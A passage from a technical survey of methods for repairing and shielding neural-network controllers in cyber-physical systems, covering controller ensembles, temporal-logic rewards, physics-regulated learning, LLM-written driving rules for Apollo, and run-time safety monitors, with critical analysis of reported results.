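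The developers report that this reduced the numbers of states, actions and transitions by more than 99 per cent. The model's size depends more on how much the scores vary than on the number of sensor readings. For example, their ball-balancing system has a much larger state space than their lane-keeping system, but its abstract model has fewer states.

The compression also discards information that may matter. Suppose two cars have the same speed score and are each 10 metres beyond the safe distance from the car ahead, but one is closing on that car and the other is falling back, both at 5 metres per second. If the required distance stays the same, their margins a second later are 5 and 15 metres. A model that contains only the scores cannot distinguish them, and an average prediction of 10 metres would be wrong by 5 metres for both. Designers can add a score that reflects the closing speed,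 but they have to know that it matters.

### One decision with three controllers

At each step, every controller proposes an action and SIEGE combines the proposals. Suppose three cruise controllers propose the accelerations below, and the abstract model predicts these rescaled scores for the next step:

| Controller | Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance score | Speed score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
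| A | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The Top-1 rule excludes any action with a negative predicted score and selects the remaining action with the highest sum. It excludes A, although A has the highest sum overall, and selects B's action, −0.5. The Top-k rule averages the k best remaining actions. With k = 2, it averages B's and C's actions and commands −1.25.

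SIEGE also includes two traditional rules that make no predictions. Plain averaging gives about −0.67. Majority voting averages the proposals in the largest group. If accelerations between −1 and +1 form one group, A and B are the majority and the car keeps its speed. The same three proposals can lead to four different actions, depending on the rule.

Averaging can also turn good proposals into a bad one. If one controller steers left around a parked car and another steers right, the averaged action steers into the car. This can happen with Top-k even when both predictions are correct, because neither controller proposed the averaged action. Top-1 avoids this problem, but it has no action to choose when the model predicts a violation for every proposal, so the system needs a fallback.

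SIEGE's other two strategies use a coordinator, another neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It observes the state and selects the controller whose action goes to the plant. In one version, the coordinator also receives the predicted scores. The coordinator's reward weights all requirements equally and heavily penalises violations, like the reward in the failed attempt to train a single controller. Choosing among competent controllers is probably easier to learn than choosing an acceleration from scratch.

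SIEGE does not change the weights of the controllers it combines, so it can repair a failure only if one of them outputs a suitable action or an average of their actions is suitable. If all three controllers brake too late, the combination will too. SIEGE can also cause regressions, because a run that was safe under one controller may become unsafe when another takes over partway through.

### Results and prediction errors

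The developers tested SIEGE on cruise control, engine fuel control, automatic parking, ball balancing and lane keeping. They compared the new strategies with the individual controllers, averaging and majority voting. They report that combined controllers did better than individual ones, that predicted scores improved the rules, and that the coordinators did best on the main requirements in every system. These results support combining controllers, but they are weaker evidence for the abstract model, because one of the two coordinators does not use the model's predictions.

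They also tested how much prediction errors matter. They built nine abstract models each for the fuel controller and the ball-balancing system, with average errors that spanned about three orders of magnitude. The three strategies that use predictions (Top-1, Top-k and the coordinator with predictions) met the requirements less often as the errors grew. In the ball-balancing system, which has one requirement for the ball and one for the plate, the satisfaction rate had fallen to about 75 per cent when the error in the plate score was around 0.0034. Errors of that size had much less effect on the requirement for the ball.

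The error of 0.0034 that caused trouble is small on a scale from −1 to 1. If the tolerance of 0.05 refers to the average error on the same scale, it permits errors about 15 times as large. Meeting the tolerance therefore doesn't guarantee that the predictions are accurate enough for a particular system.

The developers warn that the largest prediction error was much higher than the average, and that unusual combinations of state and action can lead Top-1 and Top-k to choose poor actions. In the example above, an error of 0.3 in B's distance score would turn the chosen action into a violation. Large errors may well be more common in dangerous situations, because the controllers seldom get into them and the model therefore has few examples. The developers expect the coordinator to compensate for some of these errors, because it can learn during training where the predictions are misleading,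 but this only helps in situations that occur often enough in training.

### When the requirements are incomplete

*Experimental Systems*, another page on the project's website, lists the requirements for four of the five systems. The first four requirements for cruise control are that the car keeps a safe distance, stays below the set speed, has a steady distance margin for 40 seconds, and regains that margin within one second after losing it. A car that never moves violates none of these, so the developers added a fifth requirement that the car's speed be at least 1 throughout the 50-second run.

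This excludes the motionless car, but it also forbids stopping behind a car that has stopped. If engineers put the fifth requirement into the score vector, Top-1 would exclude a full stop as a violation, even when every other action would cause a collision. A better requirement would be that the car move whenever the road ahead is clear.

Translating a requirement into a formula can also introduce mistakes. In the written description for lane keeping, a car fails the steady-state requirement if it is more than 0.5 metres from the lane's centre for 10 of the 15 seconds. The STL formula instead requires an unbroken stretch of 10 seconds within 0.5 metres. A car that drifts out for one second in the middle of the run violates the formula but not the description. A controller that follows the formula will avoid that brief drift, but may steer more harshly.

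### The robustness score as a reward

Requirements can also guide retraining. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward by hand, for example one point for each second at the right speed and a large penalty for a collision. A robustness score can replace this reward, so that training directly raises the score engineers will use to judge the run. Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson (2022) took this approach with their tool STLGym, which Lu and colleagues classify as repair by reinforcement learning with rewards generated from formal requirements. The approach requires neither the corrected actions that AutoRepair needs nor a safe planner to imitate.

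The simplest version gives the score as a reward once, at the end of the run. For a 50-second run with ten actions per second, the learning algorithm receives one number for 500 actions and must determine from it which actions mattered. A reward at every step would be more informative, but the score of an unfinished run depends on what happens in the rest of it.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) deals with this by computing an interval that must contain the final score. Suppose the requirement is that the distance margin always be at least zero, and the lowest margin so far is 3 metres. The final score can't exceed 3, because the score of an "always" requirement is its lowest value. If the margin then falls to −2, the upper end of the interval falls to −2, and nothing the car does later can raise it. For an "eventually" requirement, the highest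 value so far sets the lower end of the interval.

How training uses such an interval can change what the controller learns. For example, a designer might use the upper end as the reward at each of ten steps. A run with a margin of 5 metres for nine steps and −2 at the last one then totals 9·5 − 2 = 43. A run that starts with a margin of −1 and has 5 metres from then on totals −10, because the upper end stays at −1. Training would reinforce the run with the worse violation because that violation came late. Rewarding only the change in the upper end at each step avoids this if the algorithm does not discount later rewards, because the changes then add up to the final score minus a fixed starting value.

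Maximising the score also does more than a repair requires. AutoRepair and ContrRep treat a run as repaired once it is safe, but reinforcement learning keeps rewarding extra margin. ContrRep's cruise-control requirement is a gap of at least 10 + 1.4·speed and a speed of at most 30. A car that stands still 50 metres behind another has a distance margin of 40 and a speed margin of 30, so it scores 30, the smaller of the two. No car that moves forward can score more, so if training runs begin from a standstill, a controller that never drives is optimal. Engineers can cap the reward at a small positive score and add a separate reward for progress, but then they are again designing part of the reward by hand.

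The "scale problem" from the opening section matters here too. If two requirements are joined by "and", and one has scores in the thousands while the other has scores in single digits, the one with the small scores usually determines the reward. The other requirement may then have no effect on training until its margin has shrunk to single digits.

### Flags that record progress

Some requirements depend on the past, which a controller can't always infer from the current state. Suppose a robot can go anywhere but must visit a charging station at least once every five steps. At the same position, it may need to turn back or be free to continue, depending on when it last visited the station, so the controller can't choose correctly from position alone.

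Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action alone determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Aksaray and colleagues (2016) restored this property by treating the last τ states as one state. This turns a model with m states into one with m^τ states, so 100 positions and five steps give 10 billion states.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) replaces the stored history with flags, one for each part of the STL formula, and calls the resulting model an F-MDP. Each flag records how far its part of the formula has been satisfied. For the robot, a flag could count from 0 to 5 the steps since the robot's last visit. The model then has 100·6 = 600 states. A second six-valued flag would raise this to 3,600. In the paper's experiments, the F-MDP led to faster learning than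 the larger model that stores the history.

Flags can record danger as well as progress. For the cruise control recovery requirement, a flag could count how long the distance has been too short, so that the controller brakes harder as the one second allowed for recovery runs out.

Using flags to repair an existing controller means changing what the network receives. The old network has no inputs for them, so engineers have to add some. If the new connections start with weights of zero, the controller initially acts as before, and training can then give the flags an effect. But the training can change the old weights too, so nothing in the method itself protects behaviour that was already safe. (A later section compares STLGym and F-MDP with other repairs on this point.)

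A flag also has to track the right events. If the counter resets whenever the robot passes near the station, even without charging, the controller can learn to earn the full reward by driving past. Training cannot reveal this error because the flag and the reward share it.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) and *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* both combine STL with reward machines, which are small automata that track the stage a task has reached and set the reward accordingly.

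### Physical models in the learning process

A reward tells the network which outcomes are good, but the network still has to discover how to reach them. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an approximate model of the plant to supply some of that knowledge in advance. Their framework, Phy-DRL, adds the outputs of two controllers:

action = model-based action + learned action.

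The model-based part comes from a linear approximation of the plant. The learned part only has to correct it where the approximation is poor.

*Safety Architectures towards Reliable Learning-based Controllers in CPS*, a project description from the Technical University of Munich, also uses the same linear model to define the reward. The reward is based on a Lyapunov function, a number V that measures how far the system is from its target, much as energy measures how far a swinging pendulum is from rest. If V never rises, a system that starts in the region where V is below some limit stays there. The simplest such reward is V(s(t)) − V(s(t+1)), which is positive when the system moves towards its target.

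For example, suppose a vehicle should stay in the middle of its lane. Let s be its distance from the centre in metres and V = s². The approximate model is s(t+1) = 1.2·s(t) + a(t), and the model-based controller uses a = −0.7·s. From 1 metre, the model predicts that the vehicle will move to 0.5 metres. If the real steering is half as effective as the model assumes, the vehicle ends up at 1.2 − 0.35 = 0.85 metres, and the reward, which is the decrease in V, is about 0.28 instead of 0.75. A network that learns to add another −0.7·s restores the predicted 0.5 metres and the full reward.

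Training can therefore compensate for a wrong model, because the reward depends on where the vehicle actually ends up. But this works only if training happens on the real vehicle or in a simulator that reproduces the weak steering. If the simulator contains the same error as the model, the network learns no correction and the problem appears on the road.

Phy-DRL also edits the network to make it comply strictly with known physics. Cao and colleagues distinguish link editing, which changes the connections between neurons, from activation editing, which changes how neurons respond. For example, if physics implies that the right action doesn't depend on some input, engineers can remove the connections through which that input would affect it. The network then needs fewer weights and can't learn a false dependence from coincidences in the data. But if engineers wrongly assume that the slope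 of the road doesn't affect braking and remove those connections, the network can't learn that it does, even when trained on hills.

Cao and colleagues claim a mathematical safety guarantee for Phy-DRL. In tests on a cart that balances a pole and on a four-legged robot, they found Phy-DRL safer than learning alone or the model-based design alone, with far fewer learned parameters and fast training. The safety conditions rely on knowledge from the plant model, so the guarantee depends on the assumptions about how far the real plant can differ from the model.

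Phy-DRL is a method for building controllers, not for repairing them after a failure. Its additive design could still help with repair, because engineers could leave an existing controller unchanged and train only a correction. The correction would need limits, since the additive design alone does not keep it close to zero in states where the old controller was safe.

### Driving rules written by a language model

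All these methods need somebody to turn knowledge into formulas or equations. But traffic laws exist as text, and a general language model already contains much knowledge about driving. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to write corrections for Apollo, Baidu's driving software.

FixDrive's corrections adjust settings of Apollo's planning module, such as the target speed or the distance at which the car yields. This module is separate from those for perception and control, and FixDrive does not change a neural controller. The language model works offline, after an incident, so its slow and variable responses cause no delay on the road.

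FixDrive starts with the record of a failed run and an STL requirement. It computes the score for longer and longer portions of the run to find two moments. The violation moment is when the score first reaches zero or less, and the near-miss moment is when it first falls to a chosen threshold. Suppose the speed must stay below 60 kilometres per hour, and the car starts from a standstill and gains 1 kilometre per hour at each step. With a threshold of 5, the near miss is at step 55 and the violation at step 60.

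FixDrive then sends the language model, GPT-4 Turbo, an image of each moment, with the positions and speeds of everything around the car. The accompanying text prompts the model to act as a driver and lists the weather, the rule the car broke, the time between the images and Apollo's current settings. If the rule is a traffic law, the text includes the law's original wording.

The answer must be a program in µDrive, a small language for driving rules. Each rule has an event that triggers it, new settings and, optionally, conditions and an event that ends it. For example, a rule might lower the cruising speed to 30 kilometres per hour when the car enters a junction on green with an obstacle within 20 metres, and end when the car leaves the junction. A formal template ensures that the program has valid syntax. Sun and colleagues then replay the scenario in Apollo's simulator to check whether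 the program prevents the violation.

### Success rates and costs

Sun and colleagues used eight scenarios in which Apollo usually or always failed, and generated 20 programs for each. They also tried a version that described the two moments in text instead of images. They compared their method with REDriver, an earlier system by some of the same researchers that corrects the planned path while the car is driving.

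| What went wrong | Runs passed by Apollo (%) | Runs passed by REDriver (%) | Successful programs, with images (%) | Successful programs, text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not yield after entering a junction on green | 0 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Did not yield when turning left at a stop sign | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Entered a junction on yellow | 20 | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| Entered a junction on red | 0 | 85 | 100 | 15 |
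| Stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Drove too fast in fog or rain | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Entered a congested junction | 0 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

On average, about 51 per cent of the programs worked when GPT-4 Turbo was given images, and 18 per cent when it was given text alone. The images seem to help with spatial relationships, since text alone was just as good for the speed limit in bad weather, where positions hardly matter. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so newer models may well do better.

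Sun and colleagues also report a 100 per cent pass rate for FixDrive in every scenario, but that figure covers only programs they had already counted as successful. A program counts as successful only if it causes no violations, so the 100 per cent follows from the selection. It isn't directly comparable with REDriver's 60 or 85 per cent, because REDriver's figures involved no choice among 20 candidates. The result shows that at least one generated program worked in each of the eight scenarios, including four in which REDriver never succeeded.

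The paper's title gives a cost of $0.08 per violation, which is the price of one query that produces one program. In the hardest scenario, where 15 per cent of programs worked, an engineer would need about seven attempts on average to get a working program, costing roughly $0.50. The 20 attempts in the experiment cost about $1.60. In the scenarios with a reported total, the analysis took between 3.5 and 12 minutes each, nearly all of it spent processing the driving record. Simulating the candidate programs takes extra time.

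The near-miss threshold had a large effect on some scenarios. If it is too low, the images show a car already committed to its mistake, and if it is too high, they show no sign of danger. Sun and colleagues tried seven values, and only a threshold of 15 led to a successful program in all eight scenarios within ten queries. They used this value in the main experiment, so its success on the same scenarios may be partly luck. Even with a suitable threshold, a scenario with a 15 per cent success rate per query would fail ten queries in a row about one time in five.

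The same threshold also means something different for each requirement. For a speed limit, 15 means 15 kilometres per hour below the limit, while for collisions it means a distance of about 15 metres. A separate threshold for each type of requirement would make more sense, but engineers would have to find suitable values.

### Side effects of the new rules

To check for side effects, Sun and colleagues applied the 22 different programs from the experiments to 269 ordinary driving scenarios. Apollo completed 244 scenarios before the repair and 253 afterwards, including all of the original 244. Accidents fell from nine to eight, with no new ones. According to Sun and colleagues, the car was not at fault in any of the remaining eight.

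This is a better check than the total success rates in some other studies, because it compares the same scenarios before and after the repair. But it covers only accidents and completed journeys, so it would miss a program that could make the car break a traffic law on a journey it finishes without an accident. Even within the original scenarios, a repair can reduce the margin by which the car obeys a related rule. In the red-light scenario, the score for the green-light rule fell from 4.7 to 2.84, although the car still obeyed it.

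The repaired car was also faster on average on all three maps and spent less time stationary. Its average closest distance to other objects grew slightly, but its peak acceleration was higher, and on one map its estimated energy use rose by a third. The energy figures are hard to interpret because they are much larger than the published formula allows at these speeds. The formula adds up the changes in kinetic energy between steps, so speeding up and slowing down cancel out, and a journey that starts and ends at rest should total zero. The mismatch suggests that the calculation counted only the increases or used some other method.

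The template guarantees that a program is valid, but not that it makes sense. One published program for the car that failed to yield on green contains a suitable rule about keeping more distance from vehicles ahead, but also a rule for stopping farther from red lights, which has nothing to do with the accident. An engineer can read and delete such a rule, but could not do the same with a change to a few hundred weights. Reading the program is also the best protection against a mistaken requirement, because any program that satisfies the STL formula passes in simulation, even if the formula misstates the law.

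A sensible rule may still have no effect. Apollo's driving can be so conservative that it does not overtake even when the new settings allow it. Sun and colleagues suggest improving the prompts in such cases, but if the planning module never evaluates overtaking, engineers will have to change the module itself.

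## Correcting the controller's actions at run time

Engineers can also leave a faulty network unchanged and correct its actions before they reach the plant. This works even if a supplier keeps the network's weights secret, and the system behaves exactly as before in runs where no action is corrected. MORTAR and ADReFT judge each action with a second trained network, which is fast but sometimes makes mistakes. Simplex and tube MPC check whether a fallback could still keep the system safe after the action, so safety can be proved under certain assumptions.

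### Predicting the score of a run

The STL score of a run is available only after the run ends, so in *MORTAR*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train a network to estimate it earlier. To collect training data, they run the controller 5,000 times for 300 steps each and label every state-action pair with the score of its run. A good controller seldom fails, so they add random noise to its actions to produce more failures. The noise reduced one controller's success rate at inserting a peg into a hole from 82 to 43 per cent.

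These labels are crude. If a robot arm moves correctly for the first 250 steps of a 300-step run and then drops a cube, all 300 actions get the low score. The predictor can still learn something, since harmless actions also occur in many successful runs. But it learns to predict the outcomes of runs with noisy actions, while the controller is used without noise.

During operation, MORTAR needs only the state and the proposed action. An action with an estimated score of zero or more goes through unchanged. Otherwise MORTAR computes a replacement:

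1. Use the predictor's gradient to find out how changing the action would change the estimated score.
2. Move the action a small step towards a higher score, and repeat this up to three times. Stop early once the estimate is between zero and an upper limit, which keeps the arm from becoming so cautious that it neglects its task.
3. Multiply the total change by a factor that prevents sudden movements, and keep the result within the usual range of actions.

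The published algorithm does not check the estimate again after the third step, so the final action may still have a score below zero.

Researchers normally use MORTAR's search method to find small changes to an input that fool a neural network. Here it could find an action that raises the estimate without making the run any safer. Results with a different search method, Nelder-Mead, fit this concern. On the peg task, Nelder-Mead lowered the success rate from 82 to 74 per cent with 3 iterations and to 68 per cent with 100, while MORTAR's own search raised it to 86 per cent.

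### MORTAR's results

The experiments used a simulated robot arm with five tasks and two controllers per task, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and TRPO. Three tasks also had a version with a stricter tolerance. The "safety" requirement was always to complete the task. Wang and colleagues compared MORTAR with Safe Exploration, an earlier method that corrects actions using a linear model of the system. The table shows success rates in per cent for half of the 16 combinations of task version and controller.

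| Task and controller | No correction | Safe Exploration | MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, PPO | 82 | 74 | 86 |
| Peg in hole, TRPO | 92 | 94 | 98 |
| Ball catching, PPO | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Ball catching, TRPO | 97 | 60 | 99 |
| Point reaching (strict), TRPO | 71 | 21 | 73 |
| Cube stacking (strict), PPO | 86 | 83 | 92 |
| Cube stacking (strict), TRPO | 80 | 86 | 83 |
| Ball balancing (strict), PPO | 21 | 20 | 29 |

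MORTAR raised the success rate by between 1 and 8 percentage points in ten of the 16 combinations and left five unchanged. The result for the remaining one, ball balancing with TRPO and the standard tolerance, is unclear because the paper gives MORTAR's success rate as 93 per cent in one place and 100 per cent in another. The rate without correction was 100 per cent. The 93 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the 99 per cent for the strict tolerance, since every run that meets the strict tolerance also meets the standard one.

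These are modest gains, and the overall rates don't show whether MORTAR made any previously successful runs fail. MORTAR added an average of 1.3 milliseconds to each step, bringing the total to 8.8. That is fast enough for a robot that needs 60 actions per second, which allows 16.7 milliseconds for each. Nelder-Mead with 100 iterations took 28.1 milliseconds, which is too slow. Each predictor works for only one task and one controller, so engineers who retrain the controller also need new data for the predictor.

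### Switching to a trusted controller

Safe Exploration made some controllers much worse, and MORTAR's design does not rule out the same outcome. The Simplex architecture relies on a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. A monitor lets the network control the plant as long as the fallback could still take over safely. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

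The fallback only has to be safe, so it can be much simpler than the network. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains the switching rule with a rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as possible. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The recoverable region is the set of states in which the nearest obstacle is farther away than that, so the fallback can prevent a collision.

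Suppose the rover drives at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. An obstacle is 12 metres ahead, and the monitor checks an action every 0.1 seconds. The network outputs an action that keeps the speed constant. The monitor allows it because the obstacle will still be 11 metres away at the next check. At 11 metres the network outputs the same action, but this would leave 10 metres and no margin. The monitor switches to the fallback, and the rover stops 1 metre short of the obstacle.

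In general, the recoverable region must contain no unsafe state, and the fallback's action from any state in the region must lead to another state in it. The monitor allows the network's action only if it keeps the system in the region. Otherwise the fallback acts, which also keeps the system there. A system that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, and so never reaches an unsafe state.

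The one-weight controller from the section on provable repair shows how run-time correction differs from changing the network. Its action a is twice the state x, the plant's next state is x + a, and states above 10 are unsafe. If the fallback is to do nothing, every state from 0 to 10 is recoverable. At 9, the monitor rejects the proposed action of 18 and the plant stays where it is. A repaired network would have to satisfy the condition in every state from 0 to 10, while the monitor only has to check the plant's current state.

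Phan and colleagues describe the traditional design as one in which the fallback keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Under this design, a rover that has braked for one obstacle would never reach its destination. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the network when a simulation predicts that it won't trigger another switch for a set number of steps, or when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. Both rules are stricter than safety requires, which prevents constant switching.

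Proving a fallback safe in advance is practical only for fairly simple controllers. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks at run time, so the fallback can be a planner or a neural network. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid colliding with each other, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

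### Tube MPC

A monitor that hands control to the fallback replaces the network's entire action, even if a small change would be enough. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) instead uses an optimiser to search for the safe action closest to the network's proposed action. An action counts as safe if a plan exists that takes the system from the resulting state to a set of states already known to be safe, within N steps in total and without violating a constraint on the way.

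The real system will not follow the plan exactly, so the plan needs a margin. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume a linear model

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k),

where x is the state, u is the action and w is an unknown disturbance of limited size. A feedback rule steers the system back towards the plan whenever it drifts away. This keeps the real state within a fixed distance of the planned one, in a "tube" around the plan. If the plan stays at least that distance inside the constraints, the real system satisfies them too.

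Suppose a vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the lane's centre. Steering can move it sideways by up to 0.3 metres per step, and wind by up to 0.1. If each action corrects the deviation caused by the last gust, the vehicle is never more than 0.1 metres from its plan. The plan must therefore stay within 0.9 metres of the centre and use at most 0.2 metres of steering per step, leaving 0.1 for the correction. If the vehicle is 0.8 metres from the centre and the network's action would move it another 0.3 metres outwards, the optimiser reduces the move to 0.1. A Simplex monitor would have discarded the network's action and switched to the fallback controller.

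A planning horizon with too few steps makes the shield needlessly restrictive, but a longer one takes more computation. From 0.9 metres, the plan needs five more steps to return to the centre. With only three steps in total, the optimiser could not plan a position beyond 0.4 metres, although the lane is much wider.

If the optimiser finds no solution at some step, the system follows the rest of the last successful plan. When that plan ends, the system is in the safe set, where a simple controller can keep it safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the system stays safe for any sequence of proposed actions, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the network.

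Later methods use the same idea with other kinds of fallback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) presents *model predictive shielding*, in which the system switches to a backup controller designed in advance. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends this to plants with random behaviour. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the resulting guarantee as probabilistic, and points out that all these methods need a description of the safe states before they can plan a way back to them.

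### When the guarantee fails

The guarantees of Simplex and tube MPC hold if the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, the model's errors stay within the assumed limits, the sensors report the true state, and each check finishes in time. Small deviations from these conditions can break the guarantees. If the rover in the example is on wet ground and can only brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, but the fallback still takes over at 11 metres, so the rover hits the obstacle at about 3.5 metres per second. On dry ground, a delay of 0.2 seconds would also cause a collision, because the rover would have only 9 metres left when it began to brake.

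Delay is a problem for shields that plan. The planner that Zhou and colleagues used to generate training data was far too slow for real driving. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends reachability analysis that fits within the computing time available at each step. However, a quicker analysis may need a coarser envelope, which triggers more unnecessary interventions.

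Forecasts become less reliable over long horizons. An error of 1 centimetre per step, always in the same direction, puts the forecast off by more than a metre after 110 steps. A shield will miss violations if it ignores this error, but allowing for it means rejecting many harmless actions. "Eventually" requirements often need a long horizon because avoiding danger isn't enough to satisfy them. For example, a mountain car required to reach the hilltop can avoid collisions by staying in the valley, but it won't meet the requirement.

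The optimiser can reliably find a plan if one exists when the model is linear and the constraints are suitable, but it may miss one when the physics is nonlinear. The stored plan helps only if an earlier search succeeded, so a failure at the first step leaves the system without a tested fallback. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, covered in the next section, their tube MPC shield wrongly intervened in 41.8 per cent of the mountain-car runs that would have succeeded. They attribute the shield's poor results to long horizons and nonlinear physics.

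### Learned correction of driving decisions

A shield for city traffic would need a model of how every nearby driver and pedestrian might behave. *ADReFT* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network on recorded collisions and safe journeys. The network receives the positions, headings and sizes of surrounding objects, the car's planned path and the driving system's current decision. One part of it estimates the danger, and another selects one of ten throttle or brake levels. ADReFT cannot steer the car, and it replaces the original command only if the estimated danger exceeds a threshold and the new command is more cautious.

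The recordings have no labels marking each moment as safe or dangerous, so Cheng and colleagues count a moment as dangerous if another object is less than 1 metre away or if a collision follows within 3 seconds. In the first stage of training, the network learns to recognise these moments and brake fully. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes only the part of the network that selects the command. It rewards small changes to the original command, especially when the estimated danger is low, and gives a penalty of 10 for a collision.

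Cheng and colleagues ran the tests in the CARLA simulator with two driving systems, Roach (a single neural network) and Pylot (separate modules for prediction, planning and control). For each system, they used 200 runs that ended in a collision and 200 that didn't, from situations such as left turns and motorway exits. In the table, the rule-based method reacts to the estimated time until a collision, and the anomaly detector brakes hard in unfamiliar situations.

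| Method | Roach: collisions prevented / safe runs broken (%) | Pylot: collisions prevented / safe runs broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random corrections | 27.0 / 6.5 | 16.5 / 2.5 |
| Rule-based | 58.0 / 3.0 | 42.0 / 1.5 |
| Anomaly detector | 56.5 / 7.5 | 34.5 / 4.5 |
| ADReFT | 90.5 / 5.5 | 78.5 / 2.5 |

ADReFT prevented far more collisions than the other methods, but it broke more safe runs than the rule-based method. The paper's headline improvement of 80.5 per cent is the share of collisions prevented minus the share of safe runs broken, averaged over the two systems. This figure is misleading for ordinary driving, where safe journeys greatly outnumber collisions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 journeys with Roach would end in a collision. At the rates in the table, ADReFT would prevent about 9 of these and cause about 54 new ones. It would reduce the total only if more than about 6 per cent of journeys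 would otherwise end in a collision. Ordinary journeys are probably easier than the test scenarios, so the real rate of broken runs may be much lower, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

Fine-tuning had mixed effects. Compared with the first stage of training alone, it raised the share of collisions that ADReFT prevented by 3 percentage points for Roach and 6.5 for Pylot. The share of safe runs that ADReFT broke fell from 12 to 5.5 per cent for Roach but rose from zero to 2.5 per cent for Pylot. Most of ADReFT's benefit seems to come from recognising danger in time. When Cheng and colleagues kept the danger estimate but chose the new command at random, ADReFT still prevented 80 per cent of Roach's collisions and 63 per cent of Pylot's, though it broke more safe runs.

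By the labelling rule, only 52 to 55 per cent of the moments ADReFT flagged as dangerous were dangerous, and it missed about a fifth of the dangerous moments. It took 3.4 milliseconds per frame, compared with 25 for Roach and 89 for Pylot, so speed is not an obstacle. However, the simulator supplied perfect information about the surroundings. A real car can fail to detect a pedestrian or measure a distance incorrectly, and ADReFT would then receive the same wrong information as the driving system it is meant to correct.

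### Whether a shield makes repair unnecessary

A shield has advantages over changing the network. Engineers can add one without retraining, and if its assumptions hold, its guarantee covers failures that no test has found. It can cause a regression only in runs where it intervenes, and engineers can log and review every intervention, whereas a change to the weights can affect any run. For a system with a good physical model, a short horizon and a simple fallback such as braking, a shield may be enough to ensure safety.

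But the shield leaves the faulty network in place, so the system depends on the shield for as long as it operates. If the network often proposes dangerous actions, the fallback will often take over, and the rover will spend much of its time braking. A fault in the shield's model or sensors can let the original failure happen again. Combining several controllers, as SIEGE does, has the same limitation.

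Phan and colleagues therefore use the shield's interventions to repair the network. While the fallback controls the plant, the network keeps proposing actions but does not carry them out. A simulator computes the result of each proposal, and training penalises those that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region. The shield remains active, so a bad update to the network cannot make the plant unsafe as long as the shield's assumptions hold.

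The choice of training data made a large difference in their experiment with an inverted pendulum, in which the controller has to keep a pole upright. They trained controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms for a million steps each. In one version, the fallback's action replaced each unrecoverable action the controller proposed in the training data. In the other, the proposed action stayed in the data with a penalty. They then tested the controllers without a fallback from 1,000 random starting states. With both algorithms, the controllers trained on the replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did.

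This is probably because the replacements kept the learning algorithm from getting feedback on the network's mistakes. The result is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' success with imitating a planner, because imitation copies the safe action directly, whereas reinforcement learning must infer better actions from rewards.

Logged interventions also include false alarms. If engineers trained a driving network on every moment that ADReFT flagged, nearly half of the examples could teach it to brake unnecessarily. They would have to replay the runs without the interventions to see which interventions were necessary. Even with good data, retraining can make the network worse in situations it used to handle by itself. The shield may then prevent an accident, but a rover that used to reach its destination could stop halfway.

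## Repair that must keep verified behaviour

Most repair methods can break runs that used to be safe, and engineers find out only when they test the repaired controller. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) address this in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*. They define Repair with Preservation as the problem of finding a controller that must still succeed wherever the old one did, and that also succeeds from as many formerly failing starting states as possible. They search for this controller with Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), which they compare with five other methods in a 2025 article.

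### Why a repair breaks safe runs

If the plant is deterministic, the controller observes the full state, and a repair changes actions only in states that no safe run visits, then every safe run stays the same. Each safe run starts in the same state as before, so the controller chooses the same action and the plant moves to the same next state, and this repeats until the run ends. A failing run that reaches a state on a safe run can follow the safe run from there, although it may arrive too late to meet a deadline.

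The physics alone therefore seldom means that repairing one run must make another fail. The conflict usually arises because the network uses the same weights to compute its actions in every state. Limited sensors can also create a conflict that no choice of weights would resolve. For example, an underwater vehicle that measures its distance from a pipe but not the current has to steer the same way whether the current pushes it towards the pipe or away from it.

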